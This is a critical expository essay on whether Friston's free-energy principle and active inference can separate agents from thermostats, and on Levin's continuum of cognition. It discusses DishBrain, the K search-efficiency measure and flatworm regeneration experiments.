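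The strongest reply separates the principle from active inference. On this view, the principle is a mathematical background, while active inference is a theory of agents that makes additional assumptions. It assumes that a system has beliefs about the future and selects actions by their expected free energy. A particular animal might not satisfy these assumptions, so experiments can test them, and active inference is not empty. But if an active-inference model predicts an animal's choices well, its success supports the added assumptions rather than the principle, which would be just as true if the model had failed.

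Byrnes asked for an example of something that has homeostasis but is not an active-inference agent. He would have guessed a room with a mechanical thermostat and a heater, but his opponent had already counted that as an active-inference agent.

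## Can the free-energy principle tell an agent from a thermostat?

The free-energy principle alone cannot tell an agent from a thermostat. Friston and his colleagues accept that it covers things nobody would call agents, and they have proposed several ways to separate agents from the rest. The proposals use different terms, but they all require an agent to have a model of what would follow from different actions and to use it to choose between them. A planner meets this condition, unlike a thermostat. But the condition does not follow from the principle, and fairly ordinary computer programs meet it too.

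### Pendulums and organisms

In 1665 the physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step. Each pendulum's swing moves the beam slightly, and the beam pushes the other pendulum. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, treat the beam as a Markov blanket, since someone who knows how the beam is moving learns nothing more about one pendulum from watching the other. Because the pendulums move together, an observer could work out the state of either one from the other. On this basis the paper describes each pendulum as inferring the other, and calls this "mere" active inference. It also raises the worry that a framework which applies to pendulums may be "explanatorily empty" about autonomy.

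They answer that autonomous systems engage in adaptive active inference, which requires a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers future states and how they depend on the system's actions. The system can then choose between actions by their expected free energy. In their example, an animal that cannot swim stands near a riverbank and can step in or keep away. To choose well without trying both, it needs a model of what each would lead to. A pendulum capable of this would move from beam to beam, looking for the ones whose small movements indicated another pendulum.

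A thermostat keeps a variable within range without a model of the future. Kirchhoff and colleagues nevertheless argue that living things must have such models because they keep their vital variables within range in a changing world. Their riverbank story also fails to show that a model is needed. In the story, some animals drown, and natural selection leaves later generations with a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water. But an inherited reflex to turn away from water would keep the animals out of it just as well, without any comparison of futures.

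They also say that a system cannot be autonomous if its next state depends only on its present one. That would rule out too much. A chess computer plans, even though its next state depends only on its present state, including its memory. The test should be whether the present state includes forecasts of what different moves would lead to.

Temporal depth has nevertheless become the standard criterion. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, make it a condition of cognition. They hold that cognition requires detaching from the present and considering situations that are not actual, so responding flexibly to the surroundings, as bacteria do, is not enough. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use temporal depth to sort kinds of goal-directedness. They accept that a cup of tea cooling to room temperature has a goal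 in a thin sense, while a person who adds milk because she expects the tea to scald her has one in the full sense.

Beni and Friston group evolution with the cooling tea, and they doubt that a single cell has advanced agency. Kirchhoff and colleagues attribute temporal depth to living systems in general, and their standard example is a cell. The two papers disagree, even though Friston co-wrote both, because they argue from examples and do not measure the temporal depth of any real cell.

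### Strange particles

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues draw the line by how a thing's states influence one another. They call anything with internal states and a blanket a particle, whatever its size, and sort particles by three conditions:

| Condition | Particle that fails it | Particle that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| It has active states | Inert | Active |
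| Random fluctuations in its own states are negligible | Dissipative | Conservative |
| Its active states do not directly influence its internal states | Ordinary | Strange |

The conditions are cumulative, so a strange particle is also conservative and active. Friston and colleagues restrict claims about mind to active particles. If a thing has no active states, nothing outside it depends on what happens inside, and no one can know whether its interior minimises free energy. They give a black hole's interior as an example. Conservative particles are typically large, because the random jostling of small parts averages out.

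In a strange particle, actions do not directly affect the internal states. The internal states can only infer an action from its sensory effects, as they do with other hidden causes. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish that, to an observer, is searching for food. Under their description, the fish "believes" that it is being carried through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth, and it makes the belief true by swimming. They say that such particles look as if they have agency.

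But a thermostat also meets the condition. The heater's setting affects the control circuit only by warming the air, which changes the thermometer's reading. Random fluctuations in the device are negligible. If an engineer adds a wire that reports the heater's setting directly to the circuit, the thermostat is no longer strange, even though the circuit now receives more information about what the device is doing. The condition therefore concerns how a device is wired, and a device can meet it without planning.

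A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. In it, an arm traces handwriting-like shapes because the researchers gave it equations that draw its finger to one location after another. They compare these equations to a central pattern generator, a nerve circuit that produces rhythmic movements such as walking. The arm counts as a strange particle but never compares one plan with another. Friston and colleagues allow for such cases by deliberately not fixing how far ahead a particle looks. Temporal depth again separates particles that respond by reflex from those that show curiosity.

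### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) has the most explicit grading, which distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by how a system selects its actions.

A reactive system does not predict the later consequences of its actions. It either acts to bring about a preset sensation, as a thermostat does, or looks up the best action for its present state in a table. Some programs that learn from rewards use such a table. They store a value for each action in each state and take the action with the highest value.

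Sentient behaviour, in the paper's technical sense, depends on the expected free energy *G* of each possible plan:

probability of a plan ∝ exp(−*G*)

The lower a plan's expected free energy (*G*), the more likely the system is to follow it. The preferences in *G* concern what the system will sense.

Intentional behaviour adds a second penalty, *H*, for actions that would put an intended state out of reach:

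probability of a plan ∝ exp(−*G* − *H*)

The intended state is a state of the world as the model represents it, not just a sensation. To find *H*, the program works backwards from the goal, marking every state from which one action leads to the goal, then every state from which one action leads to a marked state, and so on until it has marked the present state. It then penalises any action after which the goal can't be reached in the remaining steps.

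Friston and colleagues tested the difference an intended state makes on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which four coloured balls are moved between three towers until they match a target. The balls can be arranged in 360 ways. Two programs attempted the same 100 problems, and each evaluated only its next move. The program that had the target as an intended state solved all 100, while the one given only a preference for how the target looks solved none that needed more than four moves.

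They suggest that thermostats are reactive, that insects might be sentient and that mammals might be intentional. They say that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a sufficiently precise model of the world. This definition is stricter than everyday usage, since most people would say that a baby reaching for a toy intends to get it.

### Neurons that played Pong

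The grades came partly from an argument over an experiment called DishBrain, which Friston co-authored. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips that can stimulate cells and record their activity. A typical chip held 800,000 to a million cells. A computer connected each culture to a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle has to hit a bouncing ball. Pulses at eight electrodes conveyed the ball's position, and the computer moved the paddle up or down according to the activity in other regions of the culture.

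The researchers could not offer a reward, because no one knows what would act as a reward for a dish of neurons. They predicted from the free-energy principle that the neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. After a hit, all the electrodes therefore delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation and the ball restarted in a random direction.

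Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen, over 399 sessions. Mouse neurons played in 101 of these and human neurons in 138. There were three controls:

- 80 sessions on chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells
- 42 sessions in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball
- 38 sessions in which random noise moved the paddle

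Only the neurons that received information about the ball improved. Their rallies became longer on average (t = 6.15 for mouse neurons and 10.44 for human ones), they missed fewer opening balls, and they had more rallies of over three hits. The human cultures started worse than the chips without cells and finished better. Chance would very rarely produce t-values this high, but t-values don't measure how large the improvement was. The play stayed modest, since a rally of four hits already counted as long. The 239 sessions with neurons also came from only 20 cultures.

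A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved over time, while those that received silence did not improve significantly. Later in the session, the silence group did better than a third group, for which the ball kept bouncing after a miss. So the neurons needed feedback as well as information about the ball to learn.

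These results fit the prediction but do not rule out other explanations. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular burst after a hit may stabilise the connections between neurons, while the random stimulation after a miss disrupts them. They propose this as a way cells might carry out what the principle describes, but it would explain the learning equally well without the principle.

A more direct test used the disorder in the neurons' firing as a stand-in for average surprisal. Disorder rose after the random stimulation, as predicted. But when the researchers adjusted for the amount of firing, disorder was higher after silence than after random stimulation, although the neurons learned less from silence. Kagan and colleagues call their findings supportive but not conclusive, and report that the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

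### Were the neurons sentient?

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues simulated the experiment to classify the neurons' behaviour. Their program played on a grid of 30 squares, received no reward, and got random input whenever it missed. Its initial model did not include its control of the paddle. Within about a minute of simulated time, it had learned which states led to unpredictable input and began to choose actions that avoided them, which produced rallies of up to seven hits. In a wider box, where the paddle had to start moving earlier, it managed four at most. The researchers then specified the states in which the paddle meets the ball as intended states, and after about three minutes the program played the harder game fluently. The real neurons had never played fluently, so the researchers suggest that the neurons' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

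The simulation shows that a planner of this kind could produce short rallies, but not that the neurons were planning. Friston and colleagues argue that learning from reward cannot explain the result, since nobody could reward the cultures. But psychologists identify a punishment by its effect on behaviour, and by that standard the random stimulation may have been a punishment. If a culture learned which of its activity patterns were followed by random stimulation and produced them less often, it would improve at Pong but still count as reactive.

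Much of the controversy concerned the word "sentience", which usually means the capacity to feel. Kagan and colleagues had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a use that some researchers rejected. Friston and colleagues replied that they mean planning with a model of consequences, and they leave open whether any experience accompanies it. But it is hard to use the word without suggesting feeling. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, discusses the challenges posed by "silicon sentience", and most people would see fewer ethical challenges if the word were "planning".

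The technical meaning of "sentient" has also changed. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues allow a thermostat "a weak sort of sentient behaviour". In the later grading, a thermostat has none. Only the threshold for using the word changed, since the equations for a thermostat stayed the same.

### How far does the mathematics reach?

All these proposals assume that the principle applies to the systems in question, meaning that they have Markov blankets and that an observer can treat their internal states as beliefs. Two groups of researchers have found that this assumption holds for fewer systems than Friston had claimed.

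In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai examined the original general formulation, which concerned systems that fluctuate randomly but have constant long-run probabilities. They showed that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways and that key steps in the derivation need unstated assumptions. They also used counterexamples to prove that the central result was false as written. They concluded that interpreting such systems as performing Bayesian inference was not sufficiently justified, but they did not rule out a corrected version that works.

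A small calculation shows how a blanket can fail. Take the outside temperature, a thermometer's reading and an internal state, each measured as a departure from its long-run average:

rate of change of outside = −outside + noise

rate of change of reading = outside − reading + noise

rate of change of internal state = reading − internal state + noise

If the three noises are independent and equally strong, the internal state and the outside temperature still have a correlation of about −0.04 once the present reading is known. The reading therefore does not act as a blanket, even though the outside affects the internal state only through it, because the internal state carries a trace of past readings. If the internal state is high for the present reading, earlier readings were probably higher, so the temperature has probably been falling and it is probably colder outside than the reading alone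 would suggest.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, Millidge and two colleagues asked how often the conditions hold. They studied linear systems like this example, but with weak coupling in both directions and a steady flow that keeps them out of equilibrium. These are about the simplest systems to which the principle could apply. The required blankets and flows existed only for a narrow range of parameters. Within that range, the influence of the surroundings on the system had to mirror the system's influence on the surroundings, which is very unusual in living things.

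They also found a faulty step in the argument that links a system's motion to inference. The argument treats the change in an average as if it were the average of the changes. Suppose the reading in the example above is 12. The internal state is then 7 on average and is rising at an average rate of 5, because it is still catching up with the reading. But the reading is falling at an average rate of 8, so the average internal state that goes with it is falling at about 4.7. The two quantities the argument equates therefore have opposite signs.

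Friston and two co-authors replied that Biehl and colleagues had criticized an early formulation. Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, who work with Friston, conceded to Aguilera's group that sparse connections do not guarantee a blanket. They then derived the exact conditions for a blanket to exist in systems whose long-run probabilities follow a bell curve.

The path-based version of the principle also avoids the first difficulty, by requiring the inside and outside to be independent given the blanket's whole history, not just its present state. In the example they are, because the history of readings contains everything about the outside that could have reached the internal state. This restores much of the principle's generality. But interpreting internal paths as beliefs still depends on a mapping that Friston and colleagues present as a conjecture, on the grounds that almost all systems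 should have one.

### Where the dividing line comes from

Even if the conjecture is right, the principle does not distinguish agents from thermostats. In the path-based version, the result about expected free energy applies to every conservative particle, and Friston and colleagues suggest that all large objects may be conservative. If the derivation holds, a thermostat also looks as if it minimises expected free energy, so minimising it cannot be what makes something an agent. If the derivation fails, expected free energy is an addition to the principle, as Millidge and colleagues argued on other grounds.

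In either case, the difference depends on whether the system itself contains a model of possible futures and uses it to choose. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that describing a system in terms of free energy does not settle what it computes. Friston and colleagues go further in the path-based paper and say that no one can tell whether such a description fits a thing's internal workings, because its blanket hides them. They add that neuroscientists do get past the blanket with brain imaging and invasive methods. This is often much easier with a machine, because an engineer can read a heating controller's program and see whether it predicts the results of several actions before picking one.

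That makes temporal depth a useful criterion, because a system can fail it. It is also more demanding than the 1943 ranking of behaviour by prediction. The cat predicts when it runs to where the mouse will be, but to show temporal depth it would also have to compare where different runs would take it.

Machines can meet this criterion. Some buildings have controllers that take in a weather forecast, simulate several heating schedules for the next day and choose the cheapest one that keeps the rooms warm. By the standard of temporal depth, these controllers belong in the same category as the tea drinker. A route planner that works backwards from a destination comes close to meeting the definition of intentional behaviour, and the only systems that Friston and colleagues showed to meet it in full were computer programs. They do say that an "unexplainable neural network" could not act intentionally,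 because it has no precise model of the world. But to know whether a given network, such as a language model, contains one, we have to study how it works.

None of the three proposals requires a system to set its own goals. The researchers chose the intended states in the Pong and Tower of Hanoi programs, and they compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. They mention that programs can also learn such states, but their definition of intentional behaviour doesn't require this, so a program whose goal was set by someone else qualifies as fully as an animal looking for food.

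## What does Levin's continuum of cognition claim, and how is a system placed on it?

Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University who first trained as a computer scientist, holds that cognition comes in degrees and that no line separates it from ordinary physics. To find out how much cognition a system has, he asks which way of changing its behaviour works best for the least effort, rather than starting by looking inside it for a model of the future. By this standard, a thermostat has a little agency, but there is nothing to gain by attributing any to a thermos flask.

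### No special material, no special origin

Levin set out his framework in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), which defines cognition as the processing between perception and action that lets a system use the past and anticipate the future instead of only reacting to the present. This definition is much broader than the everyday one and can include what single cells do.

Levin denies that cognition requires a particular material, such as neurons, or a particular origin, such as evolution. He argues that evolution keeps whichever random changes help at the time, without planning ahead. If that process can produce minds, engineers who plan ahead should be able to do so too. This is a good reason not to deny that a system has cognition merely because someone designed it, but it leaves open what engineers would have to build.

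Levin also holds that experiments, not definitions, should settle how much agency a system has. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For Levin, such a description is right to the extent that it improves prediction and control, so the amount of agency a system has depends partly on the observer.

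Thermodynamics already explains everything a thermos does, and saying that it "knows" whether to keep a drink hot or cold doesn't help anyone build a better one. But Newton's laws alone will not predict where a living mouse at the top of a hill goes, so one also needs a model of what the mouse is after.

A thermostat comes between the two. Someone who knows only that it is set to 20 degrees can predict that it will turn on the heater after a window opens, and can change its behavior by turning the dial. The thermos has no target for anyone to know about or change.

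### Persuadability

Levin calls his scale persuadability. It ranks systems by the cheapest effective way to change their behaviour. The preprint, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), illustrates it with four kinds of system, from clocks to people:

| System | Effective way to change its behaviour | What one has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Alter the mechanism | How the mechanism works in detail |
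| Thermostat | Change the target | How to read and set the target |
| Dog | Reward and punish it | What it likes and dislikes |
| Person | Give a good argument | What the person would accept as a reason |

Further down the table, an outsider needs to know less about the mechanism because the system carries out more of the steps itself. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An experimenter who tried to get this result by controlling the pigeon's neurons would have to read the visual signals, sort the videos and then make the bird walk to a button. Nobody can do that, but people can train a pigeon with rewards without knowing how its brain works.

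An observer can credit a system with too much cognition or too little. Attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat does not help anyone predict what it will do. Treating a pigeon as clockwork makes it almost impossible to control. Levin thinks biologists too often credit systems with too little. For instance, they assume that a gene network's behavior can be altered only by changing its hardware, so they do not try to train it.

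However, knowing which method takes the least effort is not always enough to place a system on the scale. One also has to know which feature of the input the system responds to. A voice-controlled lamp responds to words, but it doesn't belong with people, because Levin requires a system at the human end to understand an argument and be moved by it, "not merely triggered by signals". An experimenter could test this by varying the reasons given for a request. The lamp goes off whether someone says "lights off, it's noon" or "lights off, I'm on a ladder", whereas a person at the switch would object to the second request.

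### The "hydrogen atom" of goals

Levin's idea of a goal comes from cybernetics. He cites the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow for both his definition of cognition and his account of goals, and one of his figures adapts their ranking of behaviour. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says that since the 1940s there has been "a perfectly good science of machines with goals and memories".

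In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a system pursues a goal if it spends energy to reach a certain state from different starting points and despite disturbances. Levin answers the objection that thermostats don't have goals by arguing that human goals must have evolved from primitive versions, and that simple homeostatic circuits are an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom", or simplest unit, of goal-directed activity. On this view, a thermostat's target counts as a goal, though a very small one.

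Levin uses "stress" to mean a system's response to the distance between its present state and its target. In a thermostat, that distance is the error that drives negative feedback. His main addition to cybernetics is an account of how small feedback loops combine into large ones. Gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells through channels that let signals pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Nothing in such a signal identifies its source, so a cell responds to its neighbour's damage as if it were its own.

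Joined cells can measure a larger area, store a more complex target and act on a larger scale than one cell can. A single cell may correct only the acidity around it. If a surgeon moves a salamander's limb to another part of the body, the limb's cells will change the number of fingers to suit the new position.

Levin calls a system a self if it can pursue goals, link separate experiences in memory and respond to reward and punishment, all on a larger scale than its parts can. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, no single cell both presses the lever and receives the food. In Levin's terms, a thermostat has a goal but is not much of a self, because it cannot link experiences or learn from reward.

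### The cognitive light cone

The cognitive light cone measures how far the largest goal a system can pursue extends in space and time. Levin's term draws on relativity, where an event's light cone contains the events that could affect it or be affected by it. The cognitive light cone does not measure how far a system can sense, so the moon is outside a frog's cone even though the frog can see it, because the frog can't pursue any goal there.

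A microbe follows nearby chemical gradients over short periods. A rat remembers more and plans a little, but according to Levin it cannot care about what will happen in the next town two months from now. A person can work for the future of the planet. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes the same comparison using sugar. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a human can buy sugar for a cake or try to stabilise world food prices over the coming century.

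Ranking systems only by the size of their goals can mislead, though. A controller that kept a large reservoir at a fixed level for fifty years would have a target covering more space and time than anything a rat pursues, yet it would be as simple as a thermostat. The rat ranks higher on persuadability because one can train it. Levin would also count the complexity of a goal, which should favour the rat, but he has no agreed way to weigh complexity against size. He lists quantifying the light cone and relating it to persuadability as unfinished work.

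### Intelligence as navigation

Levin defines intelligence as skill in moving through a space of possible states towards better ones without getting stuck. He gives the example of a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence. If the dog only moves closer to its goal, it gets stuck at the fence. To succeed, it must first move away from the goal and go round.

The space need not be physical. In a space of gene activity, each point specifies how active every gene is. In a space of anatomy, each point is a possible body shape. A cell that adjusts the activity of its genes until it can survive a poison is moving through gene-activity space, just as the dog moves through a garden.

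This lets Levin compare very different systems, but a researcher has to choose the space first. The preprint lists as an open question whether such spaces are objectively real. It suggests letting machine-learning programs construct the spaces from observations, then judging them by how simple they are and how well they predict.

### Measuring the efficiency of a search

Robert Chis-Ciure, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, worked with Levin to turn this idea of intelligence into a number. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, describe a problem by its possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are ruled out, a way of evaluating states and a horizon, which is how far the system looks ahead. Their measure is:

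*K* = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the system's actual search)

A blind search picks at random among the permitted moves. If *K* is 0, the system does no better than chance, and each additional unit represents a tenfold increase in efficiency relative to blind search.

For example, suppose a thermostat has to bring a room from 16 degrees to 20, each step warms or cools the room by one degree, and the room never gets colder than 10. The thermostat reaches the target in four steps. A controller that tossed a coin at each step would need 64 on average, so *K* is log₁₀(64/4), or about 1.2.

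Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to flatworms in barium chloride, which makes their heads disintegrate. After 37 days in the solution, the worms had grown new heads that tolerated it. The activity of about 2,700 genes in these heads differed from normal. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance required the right combination of ten of those genes, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 2 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. That is about 2 × 10²¹ times as long as 37 days, which gives a *K* of about 21.

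### Who chooses the space and the baseline?

The researcher chooses both, and these choices can affect *K* more than the system does. If the thermostat's steps are a tenth of a degree instead of a whole degree, it needs 40 steps and the coin-tossing controller needs 6,400 on average. *K* rises from 1.2 to 2.2, although the thermostat heats the same room to the same temperature. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following a chemical trail to food scores about 2.2.

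The flatworm's score depends even more on the assumptions. Nobody has shown that tolerance takes exactly ten genes. If it took five, the same calculation would give a *K* of about 9, and if it took twenty, about 44. The calculation also assumes that the genes help only in the right combination. If each helped a little alone, 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 separately within one 30-hour cycle. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard their baseline as conservative because the real space of possible changes is probably much larger. A larger space would make blind search look worse, but it wouldn't show how the worm found its solution.

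They acknowledge that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search they use for comparison. They reasonably see it as an advantage that researchers must state their assumptions openly to use the measure. *K* can be informative when two systems face the same problem in the same space, but it does not show that a flatworm is 10¹⁹ times as intelligent as an amoeba.

Their estimates of the horizon have a similar problem, because they come from how long physical processes take. They give the amoeba a horizon of about one step and the flatworm one of about 22,000, the number of one-second steps in a six-hour phase before stem cells divide. By the same reasoning, a thermostat in a room that takes six hours to warm up would have a horizon of 21,600 steps, though it predicts nothing. The horizon therefore doesn't measure temporal depth in Friston's sense. And since *K* measures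 only how much better than chance a system does, a feedback loop can score as well as a planner.

### The arguments from evolution and from hybrids

Levin has two main arguments that cognition forms a continuum. One is based on evolution. Suppose humans have true cognition and some distant ancestor had none. An unbroken series of parents and offspring connects them, and each generation differs only slightly from the last. If there were a sharp line, some parent without cognition would have had a child with it. Levin finds this implausible and concludes there is no such line. He makes the same argument about development, since every person begins as a single cell.

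His other argument concerns hybrids. Engineers can combine living tissue with machinery, and Levin expects them to be able to do so in any proportion. At one extreme, a human brain controls assistive devices through electrodes and a chip, in a system that is perhaps 95% human and 5% robotic. At the other, a robot with some cultured human brain cells has the reverse proportions. Anyone who says that only living things truly have cognition should be able to say how much living tissue is enough, but Levin thinks no percentage would be convincing.

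Levin needs the argument from hybrids to extend the continuum to machines, because evolution connects people to bacteria by descent but not to thermostats.

### Does a gradual path rule out a difference in kind?

Both arguments resemble an ancient puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never makes a man bald, and no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. The lack of a sharp boundary shows only that some cases are unclear.

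Gradual causes can also have sudden effects. Water changes very little as it cools from 5 degrees to 1, but it normally freezes at 0, when the same molecules settle into a rigid structure. Similarly, a series of small genetic changes could reorganise a nervous system and produce a new ability within a few generations. Whether this has ever happened is a question for biologists, and can't be inferred from the small size of the genetic steps.

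A smooth series of hybrids between a person and a robot would not show that the two are the same kind of thing. Water also provides a parallel. At normal pressure it boils suddenly, but at more than about 218 times normal pressure, it can be heated until it resembles a gas without ever boiling. Lowering the pressure then produces ordinary steam, with no point along the way where the liquid becomes steam. Yet at 100 degrees Celsius and normal pressure, liquid water is about 1,600 times as dense as steam.

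The percentage of living tissue in a robot may be the wrong thing to measure. Two robots could have the same amount of living tissue, yet the cells in one might compare possible routes and choose between them, while the cells in the other might only detect a chemical. If cognition depends on how a system is organised, we shouldn't expect it to begin at any particular percentage.

### Levin's answer

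Levin accepts that minds differ in major ways and speaks of "great transitions", such as gaining the ability to pursue goals that outlast one's own life. But he claims that no one has shown these transitions to be all-or-nothing, or rapid compared with an individual's lifetime. On consciousness, he asks those who believe in a phase transition to name the "atomic" change in the body that produces it, meaning one that can't be broken down into smaller changes. In the preprint he goes further and calls his framework "definitely incompatible" with views that cut consciousness off at a sharp line.

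In the Thought Economics interview, Levin calls a continuum the "null hypothesis", meaning that anyone who proposes sharp categories has to argue for them. He compares such categories to the legal rule that people become adults at 18, which is useful to courts but does not mark a sudden change in anyone.

This is a good reply to someone who claims to know exactly where cognition begins. It is weaker against someone who thinks cognitive and non-cognitive systems differ in kind but the border between them is blurred, because that person only has to identify a feature that some systems clearly have and others clearly lack. The example of adulthood supports this position too, since a baby differs from an adult even though the age of 18 is a convention. Calling a continuum the null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on its opponents but provides no evidence that the continuum exists.

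Some researchers accept a continuum but limit it. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) places all living things on a single cognitive spectrum but holds that only they have cognition proper. It grants that some materials have precursors of cognition, but says that those materials lack self-maintenance and "intrinsic normativity" (roughly, that things can be good or bad for the system itself). *Taming of the abrupt emergence*, a philosophical reconstruction of the continuity argument that draws on Levin, defends only a "modest version" of the claim that mind is continuous.

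Levin's framework is most convincing as a policy for research. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, an essay on his blog, he says the right question about intelligence is "what kind and how much", not "is it or isn't it". A biologist who followed this advice would try training a tissue before assuming that it cannot learn. But the answer to "what kind" may separate thermostats from animals, and neither of his arguments rules that out.

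### Joining the framework to Friston's

Levin and Friston have worked together since at least 2015, when they and two colleagues published *Knowing One's Place*, a paper about how cells form a body. Cells in an embryo have essentially the same genes but have to do different things in different places. In the paper's simulations, every cell starts with the same generative model, which specifies the signals a cell should sense at each place in the finished body. Each cell infers its place from the signals it receives, then moves and sends signals accordingly. If its neighbours' signals do not match those the model specifies for that place, its free energy is high, and it revises its belief or moves. Free energy is lowest when every cell has found its place.

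In 2020 the two of them and two colleagues extended this approach in a paper that treats the growth of bodily form as Bayesian inference. The preprint of *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests that the overall stress in a regenerating flatworm might correspond to free energy. It also lists the connection with active inference as unfinished work, and asks whether minimising surprise is the origin of larger goals or a consequence of them. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that in separate work they evaluate states by their variational free energy and choose between plans by expected free energy.

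The collaboration expresses Levin's idea of goals mathematically and applies Friston's mathematics to a difficult biological problem. But it does not by itself turn feedback into planning. In the 2015 simulations, the researchers specified the finished body in advance, so it plays the same role as a thermostat's 20-degree setting, although it is a far more complicated target.

The two frameworks also treat the thermos differently. The free-energy principle applies to it, as to anything that lasts, because it keeps its form for years. By Levin's test, describing the thermos as an agent would be a mistake, because that description would not improve on the one thermodynamics gives.

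## What do the experiments on cells and simple algorithms show?

Levin's test for agency is whether describing a system by its goals helps someone predict or change what it does. He and others offer experiments as evidence of goals in systems without brains. To apply the test to these experiments, we can ask whether the idea of a goal led to an intervention that researchers using a dynamical model would have missed. A dynamical model is a set of equations or rules that describes how a system's state changes over time without referring to goals. Feedback models are one kind.

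The flatworm experiments come closest to passing the test, because the idea of a stored target led researchers to cut up worms that looked normal. In most of the other cases a simpler model explains the result, and in one case the design also came from the simpler model.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts off the head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues kept such pieces for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions, and then moved them to plain water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of 593 worms had a head at each end, and 72% looked normal. The rest had no eyes and no clear front or back.

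Octanol leaves the worm's tissue within a day and does not cause mutations. Yet when Durant and colleagues cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. Earlier work had also found that the change persists. The new finding concerned the treated worms that looked normal, which biologists had assumed were unaffected by the drug. When the researchers cut 155 of these worms again in plain water, 23% grew two heads. Untreated pieces of that size never do.

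Before this second cut, the normal-looking worms matched untreated ones in the activity of several head and tail genes and in the distribution of their stem cells. A voltage-sensitive dye did show a difference, at least in the outer layers of cells. Cells in an untreated worm's head are less negatively charged inside than cells in its tail, but in the treated worms that went on to grow a second head, the tail resembled the head in this respect.

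To test whether the voltage mattered, the researchers cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that makes the inside of the cells more negative. Of these, 34% grew a single head, and they kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All the worms in the control group stayed two-headed.

Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern a memory of the anatomy to be rebuilt. On this view, a normal-looking worm with altered voltage in its tail is like a thermostat that someone has reset while the heater is unplugged. The target has changed, but the change has no visible effect until the worm has to regenerate.

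A switch with two stable positions behaves in much the same way. Let *x* describe the tail, with −1 for a tail-like voltage and +1 for a head-like one, and suppose that:

rate of change of *x* = *x* − *x*³

At −1 and +1 the rate is zero. After a small push from −1 to −0.5, *x* returns to −1. A push as far as 0.2 sends *x* on to +1, where it stays after the push has ended. This explains why a brief treatment has a lasting effect and why a second treatment can reverse it. The model also needs a random step at regrowth to produce two heads in only a quarter of the worms. Durant and colleagues describe the voltage pattern as a bistable switch and propose a model of this kind. In their model, a signal from the head normally determines what grows at each wound. A head-like voltage in the tail blocks that signal, so head growth and tail growth compete, with a random outcome. Their model reproduces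 the proportions they observed.

Changing the voltage is only one of several ways to change which end grows a head. In *activin-2 is required for regeneration of polarity on the planarian anterior-posterior axis*, Cloutier, McMann and colleagues (2021) produced rear-facing heads by inhibiting a single gene. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* reports that inhibiting another gene, *β-catenin-1*, makes heads grow in place of tails, and that the core mechanism remains unresolved. In a different kind of flatworm, second heads sometimes appear spontaneously. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* describes five middle pieces with a rear-facing head, three of which kept it. When those three later reproduced by dividing, the new heads faced the same way. So a reversed body axis can persist without electrical treatment.

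According to *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. The genetic results support Jaeger in showing that voltage is not the only control, but they do not undermine the finding that changing the voltage changes the outcome.

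The idea of a stored target led researchers to make the second cut. A dynamical model with a hidden state would have led them to the same experiment, but other laboratories had not thought to do it. The idea mattered less in choosing the resetting drug, because earlier experiments had shown that the drug suppresses head growth, including the growth of extra heads.

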